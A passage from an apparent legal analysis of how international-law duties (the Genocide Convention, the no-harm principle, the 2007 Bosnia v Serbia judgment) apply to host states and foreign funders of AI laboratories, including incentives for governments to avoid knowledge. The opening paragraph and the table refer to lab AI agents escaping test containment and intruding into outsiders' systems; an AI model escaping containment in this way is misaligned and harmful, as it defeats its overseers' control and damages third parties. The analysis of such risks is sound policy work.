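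The host's limited knowledge probably protects it the first time agents escape, but the disclosures will count against it if the same thing happens again. Before the disclosures, officials could say that they knew such escapes were possible in theory but had no sign that any laboratory's test environments were failing. Afterwards, they knew of actual incidents at two companies. If agents escape in the same way in 2027 and the host has not even asked how laboratories contain their tests, the host will find it much harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

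The laboratories' foreign investors would have no additional duties under these rules. The European Union would conduct any investigation under its powers to regulate its own market, and nobody has argued that the 2007 judgment requires one.

The table sets out how the argument works in each case. The entries for funders assume that they have no jurisdiction over the laboratory.

| | Force preparing genocide uses a model | Catastrophe without specific intent | Laboratory's agents enter outsiders' systems |
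|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant duty | Genocide Convention, Article I | Prevention of transboundary harm; Biological Weapons Convention for some weapons | Corfu Channel and no-harm principles, if the systems are abroad |
| Laboratory's role | Supplies a tool | Supplies a tool, or runs the system that fails | Runs the agents that do the harm |
| Knowledge needed | Serious risk of genocide by particular people | Risk of significant or disastrous harm | Risk of intrusions, or signs that containment is failing |
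| Host state | More effort than states with less influence | Probably a duty, because of territory and jurisdiction | Possibly a duty, because of territory and jurisdiction |
| Funder abroad | Some extra effort, limited by its small influence | Probably no duty | No duty |

### A reason not to look

A duty that grows with influence and knowledge may encourage governments to limit both. Suppose two state funds each invest $500 million in the same laboratory. One negotiates a board seat and the right to see safety tests before each release, while the other takes non-voting shares and asks for nothing else. If a force preparing genocide starts to use the laboratory's model, the government behind the more careful fund must do more, even though it has behaved better, because it has more influence and is likely to learn of the danger sooner.

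This is less unfair than it looks. The duty requires reasonable effort, and the careful investor can meet much of it with rights it has already negotiated. Its director can raise the matter at the next board meeting, and it has a record showing that it tried. The passive investor avoids some work but would find it harder to do anything useful if the risk became serious. Still, a government's lawyers might well advise it to stay passive, especially since American investment rules already encourage this.

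Host states are less able to avoid having influence, because a state cannot give up jurisdiction over its own territory. But they can avoid knowledge, for instance by closing a testing institute or telling companies not to send in reports. The standard in paragraph 431 partly addresses this because it includes what a state "should normally have learned". What is normal, however, depends partly on what comparable governments do. A host that refuses to test frontier models will look negligent if most other hosts test them, but if all hosts stop testing, ignorance becomes normal and the standard becomes much weaker.

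The territorial rules handle this problem better. Coco and Dias describe the no-harm principle as requiring a state to keep up with technology, whether or not it wants to know about a danger. They also think a lack of resources does not excuse a state from acquiring reasonable means to ensure respect for the laws of war. No similar rule obliges a foreign investor to learn about the company it is buying into.

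One remedy would be to measure a funder's influence by what it could reasonably have obtained when it invested. A government that invested half a billion dollars and never asked for safety information would then be in the same position as one that asked and got it. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies with too little leverage should similarly try to increase it. But paragraph 430 refers to the capacity a state has, and in 2007 the Court assessed the influence Serbia actually had in July 1995. Governments would have to agree on a new rule to judge states by the influence they chose not to acquire, and the funders it would affect have little reason to propose one.
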